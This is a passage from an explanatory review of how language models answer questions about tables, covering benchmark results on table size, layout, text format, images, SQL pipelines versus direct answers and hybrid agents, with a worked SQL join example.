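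The lack of progress between the GPT-5 models looks more like a ceiling on text-to-SQL scores. The eleven models with the highest overall scores range from 0.529 to 0.696 on the whole benchmark, but only from 0.670 to 0.717 on text-to-SQL, where GPT-5-Chat already scored 0.704. Wrong or ambiguous reference answers would produce such a ceiling, because even a better model could match them only by luck. Unexplained codes and column names could have a similar effect, as could giving models no chance to test their queries.

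GPT-5 also barely improved on GPT-5-Chat in table joins, where the answer contains no code. GPT-5 scored 0.760 and GPT-5-Chat 0.759, and several weaker models scored slightly higher than both. This is another reason to doubt that the form of the answer explains why GPT-5 gained so little on SQL.

Reasoning models do worse on a few tasks. In column type annotation, the model must say what kind of thing a column holds, such as cities or companies, by choosing a type from an existing catalogue. GPT-4o scored 0.463, DeepSeek-R1 0.376 and o4-mini 0.367. Xing and colleagues found that the reasoning models tended to invent types that were not in the catalogue. They also read DeepSeek-R1's intermediate steps, which suggest that reasoning helps on other tasks because the model is good at coding and breaks a problem with a large table into smaller ones that involve only a few rows and columns.

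Coding questions in MMTU are harder overall, but they vary widely in difficulty. The scores for o4-mini range from 0.141 for predicting formulas to 0.874 for writing a program that turns one given table into another. Formulas are so hard to predict because it is unclear what they are meant to calculate, whereas the program-writing task gives the model the exact table it has to produce. The model's scores on non-coding tasks range just as widely, from 0.144 for error detection to 0.974 for matching records.

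### Causes of error

Xing and colleagues analysed the models' errors twice, with different results. In the first analysis, they examined ten cases from each task by hand and sorted the errors by cause:

| Cause | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Table understanding | 38% | Filling in "D. H. McFadden" where the rest of the column has full names |
| Reasoning and coding | 28% | Writing code that overlooks how some cells in a column are formatted |
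| Knowledge | 18% | Citing a catalogue entry that does not exist |
| Other | 15% | Running out of time, or facing an ambiguous question |

In a second analysis, done with o4-mini, reasoning and coding errors are the most common, at 40.3% of the total. One subcategory has 28.3% of the errors, but its parent category has only 25.6%, so at least one of these figures is wrong unless they are shares of different totals. The detailed percentages are therefore unreliable, and the ranking of the main categories needs caution too.

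Even without that mistake, the two analyses could easily disagree, because the categories overlap. Xing and colleagues class the miscounted column in the baseball example as a failure of table understanding. Someone else could reasonably call it a reasoning error, since the model went wrong while counting in its intermediate steps. The first analysis also covers only about 250 cases, so a lead of ten percentage points is near the limit of what chance alone could produce.

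The way the errors were sampled also affects the results. Taking ten cases from every task makes formula prediction 4% of the sample, but in the first version of MMTU, o4-mini got about 3,100 of the 3,626 formula questions wrong, roughly a quarter of all its wrong answers. A sample drawn from all errors would contain many more formulas and probably a larger share of reasoning and coding errors. The 38% for table understanding is an average over tasks and does not identify the most common reason for wrong answers across the whole benchmark.

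Neither analysis separates web, spreadsheet and relational tables, but the causes of error vary by task. Knowledge errors are common when a model has to link cells to a catalogue, fill in missing values or match countries with their capitals. Table-understanding errors are common when a model has to split lists into columns or find links between several tables. Text-to-SQL appears under both table understanding and reasoning because a query can fail when the model overlooks a column or gets the logic wrong.

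## Tests that change a table's size, order or text format

A performance gap between two datasets can come from the size or layout of their tables as easily as from their source. Xing and colleagues also tested some of these properties one at a time on two reasoning models (GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1) and two chat models (GPT-5-Chat and DeepSeek-V3). Other researchers have since run stricter tests of the same kind.

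### Longer tables

For the size test, Xing and colleagues sorted the questions in each task by table length in tokens and divided them into four equal groups. For all four models, accuracy fell as the tables got longer.

Sorting by length within each task prevents a hard task with long tables from distorting the result, but the cutoff for "long" varies widely between tasks. The longest quarter starts at 249 tokens for matching two records and at about 26,000 for finding columns whose text derives from other columns. The questions also differ between the length groups. In text-to-SQL, for example, the long tables may come mostly from BIRD and other difficult collections, in which case harder questions would explain part of the drop.

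The mix of datasets can hide the effect of table size. In *TABQAWORLD* (2026), accuracy was highest in the second-smallest size group. The smallest group contained 31% MMTU questions, the hardest in that study, and only 20% questions from a Wikipedia dataset on which accuracy was 91%.

Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues (2025), in *Texts or Images?*, controlled for this better. They selected 1,600 questions and separated lookup questions, whose answers appear word for word in the table, from questions that require reasoning. For both small and large tables, the lookup questions came from the same three datasets in the same proportions. A 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2 answered 88.1% of them correctly on small tables and 78.9% on large ones. Tables counted as large if they had more than 288 tokens, so size affected this model well before the table became too long for it.

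Models become less accurate on much longer tables, even when the tables fit into the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In *RUST-BENCH* (2025), three models answered questions about tables of 10,000 to 85,000 tokens. Their accuracy fell steadily as the tables grew, and faster beyond about 35,000 to 50,000 tokens, although such models can typically take in 128,000 or more. In *TableMaster*, Cao and Liu (2025) also found that accuracy fell with table size, whether they measured size in rows, columns, cells or tokens, and that it fell more for weaker models.

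Tables too large to fit in a model's input are a separate problem. *T2R-bench* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on writing reports about industrial tables, 38 of which had more than 50,000 cells. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.6 out of 100 for numerical accuracy on ordinary single tables and 28.4 on the very large ones. Its score for covering the main points fell from 60.6 to 21.1.

However, Zhang and colleagues truncated any table that exceeded the context window. The very large tables average 11.9 million cells, or roughly 36 million tokens, so a model often received only a tiny part of the data. The low scores therefore mostly reflect missing rows and are weak evidence of how well the model read the rows it received. The problem was barely visible in the reports' general quality, which a language model judge rated at 89.6, compared with 90.2 for reports on ordinary tables.

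### Finding one cell by its position

Language models have become very good at finding a single fact in a long document, and Xing and colleagues adapted this task to tables. Using 100 real tables with at least 50 rows and 50 columns, they asked for the value at a given row and column and repeated the question for positions across the table. GPT-4o scored 0.81 at "50 rows and 5 columns" but 0.43 at "5 rows and 50 columns".

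These figures probably refer to positions in a large table, because a separate table of 250 cells would take about 750 tokens and every question in this task has at least 11,123. If so, GPT-4o usually found the cell in row 50 and column 5 but missed the one in row 5 and column 50 more than half the time.

Xing and colleagues suggest that models read poorly down a column because they learn mostly from ordinary text, which runs in one direction. In Markdown, only the number of vertical bars before a cell shows which column it belongs to. The model has to keep track of 49 earlier cells to identify column 50, but only four to identify column 5. Distance from the heading cannot explain the result. In a 50-column table, GPT-4o did worse on a cell in row 5, which comes 250 cells after its heading, than on a cell in row 50, which comes 2,500 cells after its heading.

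Among later models, only the reasoning models clearly improved on these results:

| Model | Type | Score for finding one cell |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 0.446 |
| GPT-5-Chat | Chat | 0.546 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.703 |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning | 0.920 |

A reasoning model can count the columns in its intermediate steps, which probably explains much of the improvement. GPT-5's average is too high for it to usually fail in any large region of the table, but DeepSeek-R1 still missed three cells in ten. The weakness is therefore a poor basis for judging the best current models, though it still matters for chat models and small models that companies run themselves.

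In *NeedleInATable* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 found cells more easily when the question described their content than when it gave their position. Across 750 tables, GPT-4o correctly answered 26.0% of the questions that gave a position, such as the third row and fourth column, and 68.3% of those that described the content, such as "What is the result on 20 August 1960?" For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 65.9% and 81.0%. On tables cropped to between 8 by 8 and 32 by 32 cells, accuracy on position questions fell as the tables got larger. Cells in the first and last rows were easier to find than those in the middle.

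A model can also handle many columns if it can tell which one it needs. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) tested a model on CSV tables with the correct answers in one column, so the model only had to recognize that column and copy from it. Its scores were at or near the maximum for most table widths, up to 60 columns, and did not clearly decline as the tables got wider.

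### Writing the same table by row or by column

Adding columns to a table changes two things at once. The table gets wider, and in the usual row-by-row text each value moves further from the value above it. Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026), in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, separated the two by writing identical tables in two ways. In their column-by-column format, part of the shop table would look like this:

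```
Column Shop: Alder Birch Cedar Dogwood Elm
Column March sales: 120 90 80 60 50
```

Every table had 256 cells, in one of five shapes from 64 rows by 4 columns to 4 rows by 64 columns. The question gave a value in one column and asked for the value in another column of the same row, like asking for Cedar's March sales. Three small models answered 300 such questions for each shape in each format. The table below shows the lead of the row-by-row format in percentage points, with a minus sign where the column-by-column format did better:

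| Model | 64 rows, 4 columns | 16 rows, 16 columns | 4 rows, 64 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 42.3 | 1.3 | −39.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 51.7 | 6.0 | −35.0 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 54.0 | −17.7 | −59.0 |

The errors also reversed. On the widest tables in row-by-row text, Qwen2.5-Coder chose a cell from the correct row 69% of the time but from the correct column only 4% of the time. On the tallest tables in column-by-column text, it chose the correct column 77% of the time and the correct row 7%. The models seem to connect values that are close together in the text but not those that are far apart.

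The position of the headings mattered too. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues wrote the values column by column but listed all the headings first. Accuracy fell to 6%, compared with 36% when each heading was next to its own values. In row-by-row text, doubling the number of columns cut the odds of a correct answer by 59%, while doubling the number of rows cut them by 20%.

This is the strongest evidence that wide tables are hard mainly because of how developers write them out. But the models have only about three to four billion parameters and the tables contain random strings, so the effect is probably much smaller for a model like GPT-5. Still, it shows how results could differ between sources even if the source itself doesn't matter. Writing a table out row by row hurts performance little for a typical web table, which has four columns, but a lot for a wide database table or worksheet.

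### What happens inside the model

The internal workings of small models fit this account. As a model processes each token, a mechanism called attention determines how much it draws on each earlier token. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found two common attention patterns when models read Markdown tables. In one, the model attends to nearby cells in the same row, especially the first. In the other, it attends to earlier cells in the same column, which are spaced one row apart in the text. The second pattern requires the model to track positions over longer stretches of text, which may be why models lose track of columns more easily.

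Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, tracked attention through the layers of 16 models. The early layers spread attention across the whole table, the middle layers concentrate it on the cells relevant to the question, and the late layers increase those cells' influence on the answer.

To check that the models depend on these stages, the team blocked attention to the table in a quarter of the layers at a time. Blocking either of the first two quarters lowered scores by 44 to 65 points. Blocking the last quarter had little effect on models based on Meta's Llama, such as TAMA, which lost 6.5 points. Scores for models based on Qwen fell sharply whichever quarter the team blocked, so the division into stages is less clear for them.

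Many wrong answers began when the model failed to find the right cell. On simple lookup questions, the middle layers had missed the correct cell in 53% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors and 74% of Qwen2.5 7B's. The study's tables averaged about 1,000 tokens or fewer, so small models can fail to find a cell even in a short table.

### Shuffled rows and columns

The order of rows and columns should not affect what a relational table means. Xing and colleagues shuffled the rows, the columns or both. Scores fell below those for the original tables in all three cases, and shuffling columns lowered them more than shuffling rows.

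The team left the three leftmost columns in place because they often contain the names or keys that identify each row. Shuffling the columns therefore doesn't change a table with four or fewer. The measured drop must come from wider tables, where the effect is larger than the average across all tables.

Shuffling can separate columns that belong together, such as wins and losses, which would make them harder to connect if models rely on nearby text. It also makes a public table look different from any copy the model saw in training, so some of the drop could occur because the table is less familiar. In a spreadsheet, order can carry meaning. If the total row of the shop workbook moved to the middle of the list, `=SUM(C2:C6)` would no longer be the right formula. Xing and colleagues do not give separate results for spreadsheets, so the test cannot show whether shuffling hurts performance more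 on spreadsheets than on web tables.

### Markdown, CSV, JSON and HTML

Text format made only a small difference on MMTU, particularly for the two reasoning models. HTML was the weakest format. The chat models did best with JSON, which repeats the column name beside every value, and Xing and colleagues believe this repetition helps most in long tables. This fits Ma and colleagues' finding that headings work best next to their values.

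However, the best format depends on the table. In *TeleTables*, HTML gave the best results for most models, probably because its tags show which cells a heading covers. Telecom tables often have several levels of headings, while most MMTU tables are plain grids. *LTEM* (2026) compared six formats across five models. An extended version of Markdown was about as accurate as HTML and used fewer tokens, but the formats ranked differently on a dataset with more complex tables.

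The effect of a table's format can depend on the kind of question. On *NeedleInATable* tables with merged cells and several levels of headings, DeepSeek-R1 answered 72.4% of questions about a cell's position correctly in Markdown but only 9.6% in HTML. When the questions described the cell's content instead, it scored 85.6% in Markdown and 84.8% in HTML. HTML usually writes a merged cell only once, with the number of columns it spans, so counting the cells in a row gives the wrong column.

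A format can also affect results through its length. In *T2R-bench*, DeepSeek-R1's average score was 62.7 with Markdown, 60.0 with HTML and 58.1 with JSON. JSON's repeated column names take up space, so more of a large table gets cut off.

Format has little effect on the best agents. In *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (McMillan, 2026), 11 models wrote SQL after searching files that described a database in Markdown, JSON, YAML (an indented list format) or TOON (a compact format designed for language models). Average accuracy by format ranged from 72.3% to 75.4%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Accuracy varied between formats by 2 to 5 percentage points for the three strongest models, but by 20 for Llama 4 Maverick.

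In one experiment, TOON files were about 25% smaller than YAML files, but models used 38% more tokens on average when working with them. Each search returned denser text, and some models tried several familiar search patterns before finding one that worked. The files contained only the names and descriptions of tables and columns, so the experiment does not show how well the models would read the data itself in each format.

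### Tables as images

Giving a model an image of the table instead of text does not reliably help. Zhou and colleagues concluded that images work better than text for the 72-billion-parameter model, but they compared a model that accepts images with a related text-only model, so the models differed as well as the input. When the model that accepts images received the same tables as text, it did about as well as with images on two of the four kinds of question. With images, it scored 6.4 points higher on reasoning about small tables and 3.5 points lower on lookups in large ones. The six smaller models did better with text when tables were large.

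Text also outperformed images in *TeleTables*, where a model from the same family scored 85.6% with HTML and 77.2% with images. But images can use fewer tokens. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* compressed each table image to 64 tokens. For two of the models tested, this used 8 to 35% fewer tokens in total than Markdown, and accuracy ranged from 0.7 points lower to 8.5 points higher. For the other models, choosing between Markdown and compressed images meant trading accuracy against token use.

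Ordinary screenshots and photographs are harder. *WildTableBench* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has 928 questions about 402 table images collected from forums and websites. Gemini 3 Pro answered 67.9% correctly, and the other 20 models all scored below 50%. Accuracy was lower for cells further down or to the right. The benchmark has no text versions of these tables for comparison, so difficult questions may account for some of the low scores.

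Colour was the hardest category for most of the leading models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 55.8% on questions about colour, GPT-5.2 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 20.8%. An image of the shop workbook would show the yellow cell that a CSV file leaves out, but these models would often fail to use its colour correctly.

Good text conversion can help with scanned documents. *OfficeQA Pro* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) gave agents nearly a century of US Treasury bulletins, which are full of complex tables. Converting the pages into structured text with Databricks' own software raised the agents' scores by a relative 16.1% on average.

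### Large tables when a model can run code

Table size should matter much less when a model writes a query or program. The most direct test is a 2025 competition called DataBench, which had one part that used whole datasets and another that used samples of at most 20 rows from the same datasets. The system in *Agentic LLMs for Question Answering over Tabular Data* (2025), which writes SQL and checks and revises its answers, scored 70.5% on the whole datasets and 71.6% on the samples.

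The number of rows therefore made almost no difference to this system. The competition's much weaker baseline also scored about the same on both parts (26% and 27%), so the result does not prove that code was the reason. The comparison also does not test width, because the samples had fewer rows but not fewer columns. Two other studies support the use of code more directly. Site, Erdemir and Eryiğit (2025), in *ITUNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 8*, found that generating Python worked better than the alternatives in the same competition. In *Same Content, Different Representations* (2025), systems that write SQL stayed competitive on long tables with regular columns, while GPT-4o reading the table directly fell to 28.9%.

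Selecting the relevant data first also helps. *TableRouter* (2026) builds a short set of evidence for each question instead of giving the model the whole table. On tables with more than 100,000 rows, three models scored 47 to 61% with this method, compared with 26 to 33% for the best alternatives. Only two tables were that large, with 72 questions between them, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. With one of the models, the method's prompts averaged about 900 to 1,700 tokens, compared with 15,000 to 24,000 when the table was cut to fit.

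Agents can also find the right tables in very large databases. In McMillan's experiments, Claude models almost always did so when a single file described up to 1,000 tables. They remained highly accurate with 10,000 tables when the descriptions were split into files of about 250 tables each. Compared with putting the whole description in the prompt, giving models access to files raised the accuracy of the stronger commercial models by 2.7 percentage points but lowered that of the open models by 7.7.

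Workbooks are often small enough that length is not the main obstacle. The median file in *GDP.xlsx* has about 3,600 filled cells and would take about 11,000 tokens as plain text. Untidy data lowers a model's performance more when it writes code than when it reasons in words. When Cao and Liu gave a model the same content in a messier form, its performance fell by 31.8% with code and by 20.5% with verbal reasoning.

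## An experiment that puts the same data in two forms

Cao and Liu found that untidy data hurts code more than verbal reasoning, which suggests that the effect of an irregular table depends on how a system arrives at its answers. Yue Zhang, Seiji Maekawa and Nikita Bhutani tested this directly in *Same Content, Different Representations* with RePairTQA, a benchmark that pairs each question with two versions of the same table. The structured version has a separate column for each kind of fact, while the semi-structured version has some of those facts inside sentences. The correct answer is the same for both.

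### How the conversion works

To convert a structured table, GPT-4o first marks the columns that would read naturally in a sentence, such as names, prices and places, and rejects technical ones such as ID numbers. It suggests a few combinations of the suitable columns, and the team samples from these at random. GPT-4o then writes five sentence templates for the combination, each with one slot per column, and people lightly correct them. A program fills the slots with the values from each row, puts the sentences in one new column and deletes the original columns.

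Suppose that the conversion picks region, sales and status from the shop table, with the template "This shop in the {Region} sold {March sales} in March, a {Status} figure." The result is:

| Shop | Description |
|---|---|
| Alder | This shop in the North sold 120 in March, a final figure. |
| Birch | This shop in the South sold 90 in March, a final figure. |
| Cedar | This shop in the North sold 80 in March, a final figure. |
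| Dogwood | This shop in the North sold 60 in March, a provisional figure. |
| Elm | This shop in the South sold 50 in March, a final figure. |

A reader of the sentences can still add Alder's 120 to Cedar's 80, but a query that sums the sales column fails because that column no longer exists. SQL can search the sentences for "North" and "final", but it would have to extract the sales figures from the text before adding them.

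### Direct answers, SQL and hybrids

The study compares three families of systems. In the direct family, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B receive the whole table in Markdown and return an answer without an explanation.

The SQL family has two members, a simple pipeline and XiYan. In the simple pipeline, a model receives the names of the tables and columns, the keys and a few sample values from each column. It writes one query, which a database program runs. XiYan searches for the columns and values that a question refers to, generates several queries and picks one. In this study it runs on GPT-4o.

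The hybrids, H-STAR and Weaver, use both SQL and a model's reading of the text. H-STAR first cuts the table down to the relevant rows and columns, then uses SQL for calculations and the model for other reasoning. Weaver writes a plan, assigns each step to SQL or the model, and passes the resulting table to the next step. With the shop sentences, a hybrid could use the model to copy each region, sales figure and status into new columns, then use SQL to calculate the sum.

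RePairTQA draws its 1,628 questions from BIRD's databases, MMQA (a collection of questions about several tables) and TableEval (a collection of web tables). GPT-4o judges whether each answer means the same as the reference answer, and its judgments matched a person's in 96 of 100 sampled cases.

### The cost of free text

These are the study's overall results, from the largest drop to the smallest, with the drop in percentage points calculated before rounding:

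| Family | System | Structured (%) | Semi-structured (%) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | XiYan | 69.6 | 24.1 | 45.5 |
| SQL | Simple pipeline | 69.1 | 38.7 | 30.5 |
| Hybrid | Weaver | 62.2 | 57.7 | 4.5 |
| Direct | GPT-4o | 45.4 | 41.9 | 3.4 |
| Hybrid | H-STAR | 49.5 | 47.1 | 2.3 |
| Direct | Qwen3-235B | 38.2 | 36.7 | 1.5 |
| Direct | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1 | 50.8 | 1.3 |

The SQL systems did best on structured tables and worst or nearly worst when the same data was written in sentences. For example, both SQL systems correctly found the ten suppliers with the highest account balances when the balance had its own column, but when it was in a sentence, they returned wrong results or queried a column that no longer existed. Weaver, a hybrid, failed in the same way, so hybrids can also fail if their plans rely on a missing column.

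The overall averages do not quite match the study's more detailed results. For example, weighting each group of questions by its size gives Weaver 58.4% and 53.2%. The detailed results also have no multi-table scores for the hybrids, so Weaver's figures cover a different and possibly easier set of questions. Weighting the results this way hardly changes the drops, which are about 3 points for GPT-4o, 5 for Weaver, 31 for the simple pipeline and 45 for XiYan.

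The size of the SQL drop must also depend on which columns the conversion removes, since a query that needs only the remaining columns should still work. Results by table width fit this explanation. On tables with up to five columns, the simple pipeline fell from 76.5% to 48.8% and XiYan from 75.2% to 24.2%. On tables with more than 20 columns, where the conversion probably keeps most columns, the pipeline fell only from 57.3% to 47.2% and XiYan from 56.2% to 43.8%.

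The team compared several ways of choosing which columns to convert into sentences, but only with GPT-4o answering directly. Its accuracy stayed between 42.2% and 46.5%, and was highest when exactly the columns needed for the question were converted. That would probably be the worst choice for a SQL system, because those columns would no longer be in the table. The drops of 30 and 45 points are therefore averages over questions that needed a converted column and questions that did not.

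### Length, complexity, joins and headings

The study also divides the questions into seven groups. Each pair of figures below gives the percentage accuracy on structured tables, then on semi-structured tables. Long tables have at least 100 rows, and "multi-step" questions require filtering, comparing or calculating. The table includes Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger direct model that the team tested separately.

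| Questions | Number | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Simple SQL pipeline | Weaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup, short database tables | 95 | 89.5 → 90.5 | 92.6 → 88.4 | 87.4 → 62.1 | 88.4 → 91.6 |
| Lookup, short web tables | 169 | 71.6 → 63.3 | 81.1 → 73.4 | 24.3 → 16.0 | 86.4 → 76.3 |
| Multi-step, short database tables | 435 | 46.9 → 43.6 | 76.6 → 73.9 | 74.8 → 48.2 | 57.5 → 49.7 |
| Lookup, long database tables | 78 | 53.8 → 48.7 | 60.8 → 59.5 | 64.1 → 51.3 | 53.8 → 55.1 |
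| Multi-step, long database tables | 258 | 21.3 → 20.5 | 41.3 → 34.0 | 62.6 → 38.0 | 31.8 → 29.5 |
| Several short tables | 427 | 53.4 → 50.8 | 82.4 → 78.5 | 83.4 → 34.0 | – |
| Several long tables | 166 | 19.9 → 16.9 | 35.5 → 29.5 | 71.7 → 30.7 | – |

Within each row, the two figures for a system come from the same questions. Comparisons between rows are weaker, because they involve different questions and sometimes different datasets.

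The SQL systems lost the least accuracy on longer tables. On structured single tables from BIRD, the simple pipeline fell from 77.0% on short tables to 62.9% on long ones, while GPT-4o's accuracy nearly halved. One task was to find the ID of the youngest user in a table with hundreds of rows. The pipeline used a query to find the lowest age. The direct models and Weaver gave wrong IDs, and H-STAR responded that the question had no answer because many cells were empty.

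The gap between GPT-4o and the pipeline was wider on multi-step questions. On structured tables from BIRD, GPT-4o correctly answered 73.4% of the lookups but only 37.4% of the multi-step questions, while the pipeline answered 76.9% and 70.2%. Having to answer without an explanation probably lowered GPT-4o's score. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, slightly outscored the pipeline on multi-step questions about short tables. But reasoning alone was not enough, since Qwen3-235B also reasons first and scored only 37.6% on the same questions.

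The pipeline's accuracy on structured data rises from 71.5% for single tables to 82.3% for several. Having to join tables cannot make a question easier, so the MMQA questions must be easier for SQL than the BIRD questions in some other way. The drop within the MMQA questions is therefore better evidence than a comparison between the two groups. Converting the tables lowered the pipeline's accuracy by 49 points on several short tables, compared with 27 on multi-step questions about one short table. A query across several tables probably uses more columns, which makes it more likely to need one that was lost in the conversion.

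The test of schema quality comes closest to comparing sources, because it uses lookups in both BIRD's databases and TableEval's web tables, which often have missing or inconsistent headings. In the structured versions, the pipeline scored 63 points lower on the web tables than on the databases, GPT-4o 18 points lower and Weaver only 2 points lower. H-STAR scored higher on the web tables, with 88.2% against 75.8%. Weaver renames unclear columns before it writes SQL, and H-STAR removes irrelevant rows and columns.

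In one example with incomplete headings, a table of taxi fares leaves the rest-day fare for 5 to 8 p.m. blank because the weekday fare also applies. The direct models inferred this, while the SQL systems and hybrids did not. In another table, the reference for a cancer drug appears only in a description column. The hybrids found it, the SQL systems returned nothing and the direct models invented references. The web tables also have different questions about different subjects, so the 63 points do not measure the effect of using a web table instead of a database.

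### What the experiment can establish

The paired tables are strong evidence that free text caused the SQL systems' drop, because nothing else about the questions changed. Some of the direct models' small drop could come from longer input, since sentences take more tokens than bare values.

The generated sentences are also tidier than most real ones. Every value appears exactly as it did in its column, and none is missing. People who write notes in a worksheet leave things out, use different words for the same status and refer to other cells. None of the conversions adds merged cells, colours or subtotals. The drops of 1 to 3 points therefore probably underestimate how much real irregular tables lower the scores of models that answer directly.

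*RUST-BENCH* provides a partial check using human-written text in tables of research grants and basketball games. The passages average more than 400 tokens, far longer than the sentences in RePairTQA. Two systems based on SQL matched the reference answer 15.3% and 13.6% of the time, while the best specialised table system reached 42.3% on the grants. GPT-4o-mini scored 44.4% on the grants when it reasoned in words and 32.8% when it wrote a program. These results agree with the main finding of RePairTQA, but RUST-BENCH has no structured versions of its tables, so the scores can't be used to determine how much of the difficulty comes from the text.

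For the kinds of irregularity tested, the drop in score depended far more on the method than on the model. XiYan and the direct version of GPT-4o used the same model, but XiYan lost 45 points and direct GPT-4o lost 3. Irregularity also matters when comparing sources, since a regular table from Wikipedia can suit SQL well, while a company database with its key facts in a notes column may not.

The choice of model did have a large effect on overall accuracy. Averaged over all seven groups by size, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 69.0% of the questions on structured tables and 64.3% on semi-structured ones, about 20 percentage points more than GPT-4o on each. On semi-structured single tables, its accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 53.2% for Weaver.

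These results undercut some of the study's practical advice. The *Same Content, Different Representations* slides recommend SQL for clean structured tables and hybrids for structured tables with incomplete headings. For semi-structured data, they recommend SQL for long tables, direct answers for lookups in short tables, and hybrids for multi-step questions about short tables. But a good direct model did better on those multi-step questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 63.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.9%, while Weaver, a hybrid, scored 49.7%. The advice for long semi-structured tables rests on a small lead, with the SQL pipeline answering 41.1% of the questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 39.9%.

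### Newer models and better hybrids

Maekawa and Bhutani returned to RePairTQA in *From Textual Columns to Query Plans* (Shahbazi et al., 2026), which ran every method on a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, using up to 100 questions from each group. The SQL methods were again much less accurate on semi-structured tables. Direct answers were right 60% of the time, and a new hybrid called OmniTQA was right 74% of the time. OmniTQA's lead was largest on questions about several long tables, 77% to 50%, though this group had only 50 questions.

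OmniTQA breaks a question into small steps and sends each to a database or to the model. Earlier hybrids require the necessary columns to exist already, whereas OmniTQA can create them from text along the way. It also writes six different plans, runs them all and has a model choose the best answer. Some of its 14-point lead may come from these extra attempts, since the direct method answers only once. But the plans had to differ to help. When the team sampled six without asking for variety, accuracy fell by 6 to 12 points on the three groups tested.

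Shahbazi and colleagues also checked OmniTQA's failures on RePairTQA by hand. They traced most of them to faults in the benchmark, including wrong reference answers, ambiguous questions and missing data. The judge also sometimes rejected correct answers. Such faults generally lower scores for both versions of a table, so they are unlikely to have caused the SQL drop, but they make every system look less accurate than it is.

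Other researchers turn text into columns as a separate step. *QUIETT* (2026), for example, does so before anyone asks a question. A model writes test questions to find problems in a table, such as inconsistent formats or several facts in one cell. Code then produces a clean version that can be used for all later questions. This is risky because nobody knows yet which facts those questions will need.

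*Semantic Atoms for Scalable Text Analysis in Data Analytics* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that creates columns only when a request needs them. If an analyst asks whether frustrated customers wait longer for a solution, a model reads each complaint and gives it a frustration score. Ordinary code then sorts the scores and runs the statistics. On 40 requests about spreadsheet tables, the system preserved complete results at least as well as its rivals in five classes of work, but a plain coding agent matched it in three of them. The comparison measures agreement with an earlier run of the same system, so it favours that system and does not show that its answers are correct.

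(Free text is only one way to change a table's form. *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026) applies the same kind of control within databases, by dividing the same data into tables in several ways and asking a model the same questions about each version.)

### Agents that can choose their own method

A current agent can read a few rows, write a query, run a program or ask another model to interpret the text, so it need not belong to just one of the three families, but in practice agents tend to use code. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) tested three agents on 104 questions, 84% of which depend on facts embedded in text. Much as in RePairTQA, they had GPT-4o insert values into existing text and then deleted the original columns. GPT-5.5 did best, with 57% of its attempts correct.

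Almost all the agents extracted facts with regular expressions, which are patterns that match text. These work well when every sentence has the same form. In a set of patent records, however, dates appeared as "dated 5th March 2019" or "March the 18th, 2019", among other forms, and no agent answered any of the questions correctly. In a set of cancer records, a pattern for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE". Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a language model extract the values instead, and only in one of the 17 datasets. The questions also involve several databases and mismatched keys, and there is no clean version for comparison, so the 57% does not measure how much free text alone reduces an agent's performance.

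Better models have since narrowed the advantage of specially designed methods. *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* (Patel, Jha and colleagues, 2026) compared general coding agents with systems built for questions about data, using three OpenAI models. With o3, from early 2025, a specialised SQL system beat the coding agent on questions that combine calculation with interpretation and general knowledge. With GPT-5.6 Sol, from mid-2026, the coding agent was clearly ahead and about as accurate as queries that experts wrote by hand. The team had to rebuild part of the SQL system from its published description, which may have weakened it.

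On the benchmark with facts buried in text, the coding agent scored more than 35 points higher with GPT-5.6 Sol than with o3 and used less than half as many tokens. More than 60% of its remaining failures on the two benchmarks came from misreading the question, choosing the wrong data or matching records incorrectly.

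## Database benchmarks and questions over several tables

A model can more easily choose the wrong data or match records incorrectly when the facts are spread over several tables. It has to find the tables that hold the facts and the columns that link them, join the rows, and then compute the result. Text-to-SQL benchmarks have tested this on increasingly large databases. Scores fell steeply as the databases grew, but the number of tables was not the only thing that changed.

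### One join by hand

Take the shop database's `staff` table again, now with a column for each employee's role, in which T marks a trainee and S a salesperson:

| id | name | role | store_id |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Farah | T | 3 |
| 2 | Goran | T | 5 |
| 3 | Hana | S | 1 |
| 4 | Ivo | S | 4 |
| 5 | Jun | S | 2 |

The question is how much the shops with a trainee sold in March. The table `stores` looks relevant, but the answer needs nothing from it. The trainees are in `staff`, the amounts are in `march_sales`, and the shop number links the two:

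```
SELECT SUM(m.amt)
FROM staff AS s
JOIN march_sales AS m ON s.store_id = m.store_id
WHERE s.role = 'T';
```

Now suppose that a model writes `s.id = m.store_id` instead, and so treats each employee's own number as a shop number:

| Trainee | Sales found through `store_id` | Sales found through `id` |
|---|---|---|
| Farah | 80 (shop 3) | 120 (shop 1) |
| Goran | 50 (shop 5) | 90 (shop 2) |
| Total | 130 | 210 |

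The correct answer is 130, but the query returns 210 without an error, every employee number matches a shop, and the result is well below the company's total of 400. An agent that checks its own results would therefore have no obvious reason to try again.

A join on the right key can still produce a wrong total. If Elm (shop 5) took on a second trainee, the join would return two rows for Elm and the sum would count its 50 twice, giving 180. The query would have to list each shop only once before adding up the sales.

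### Finding the tables and the keys

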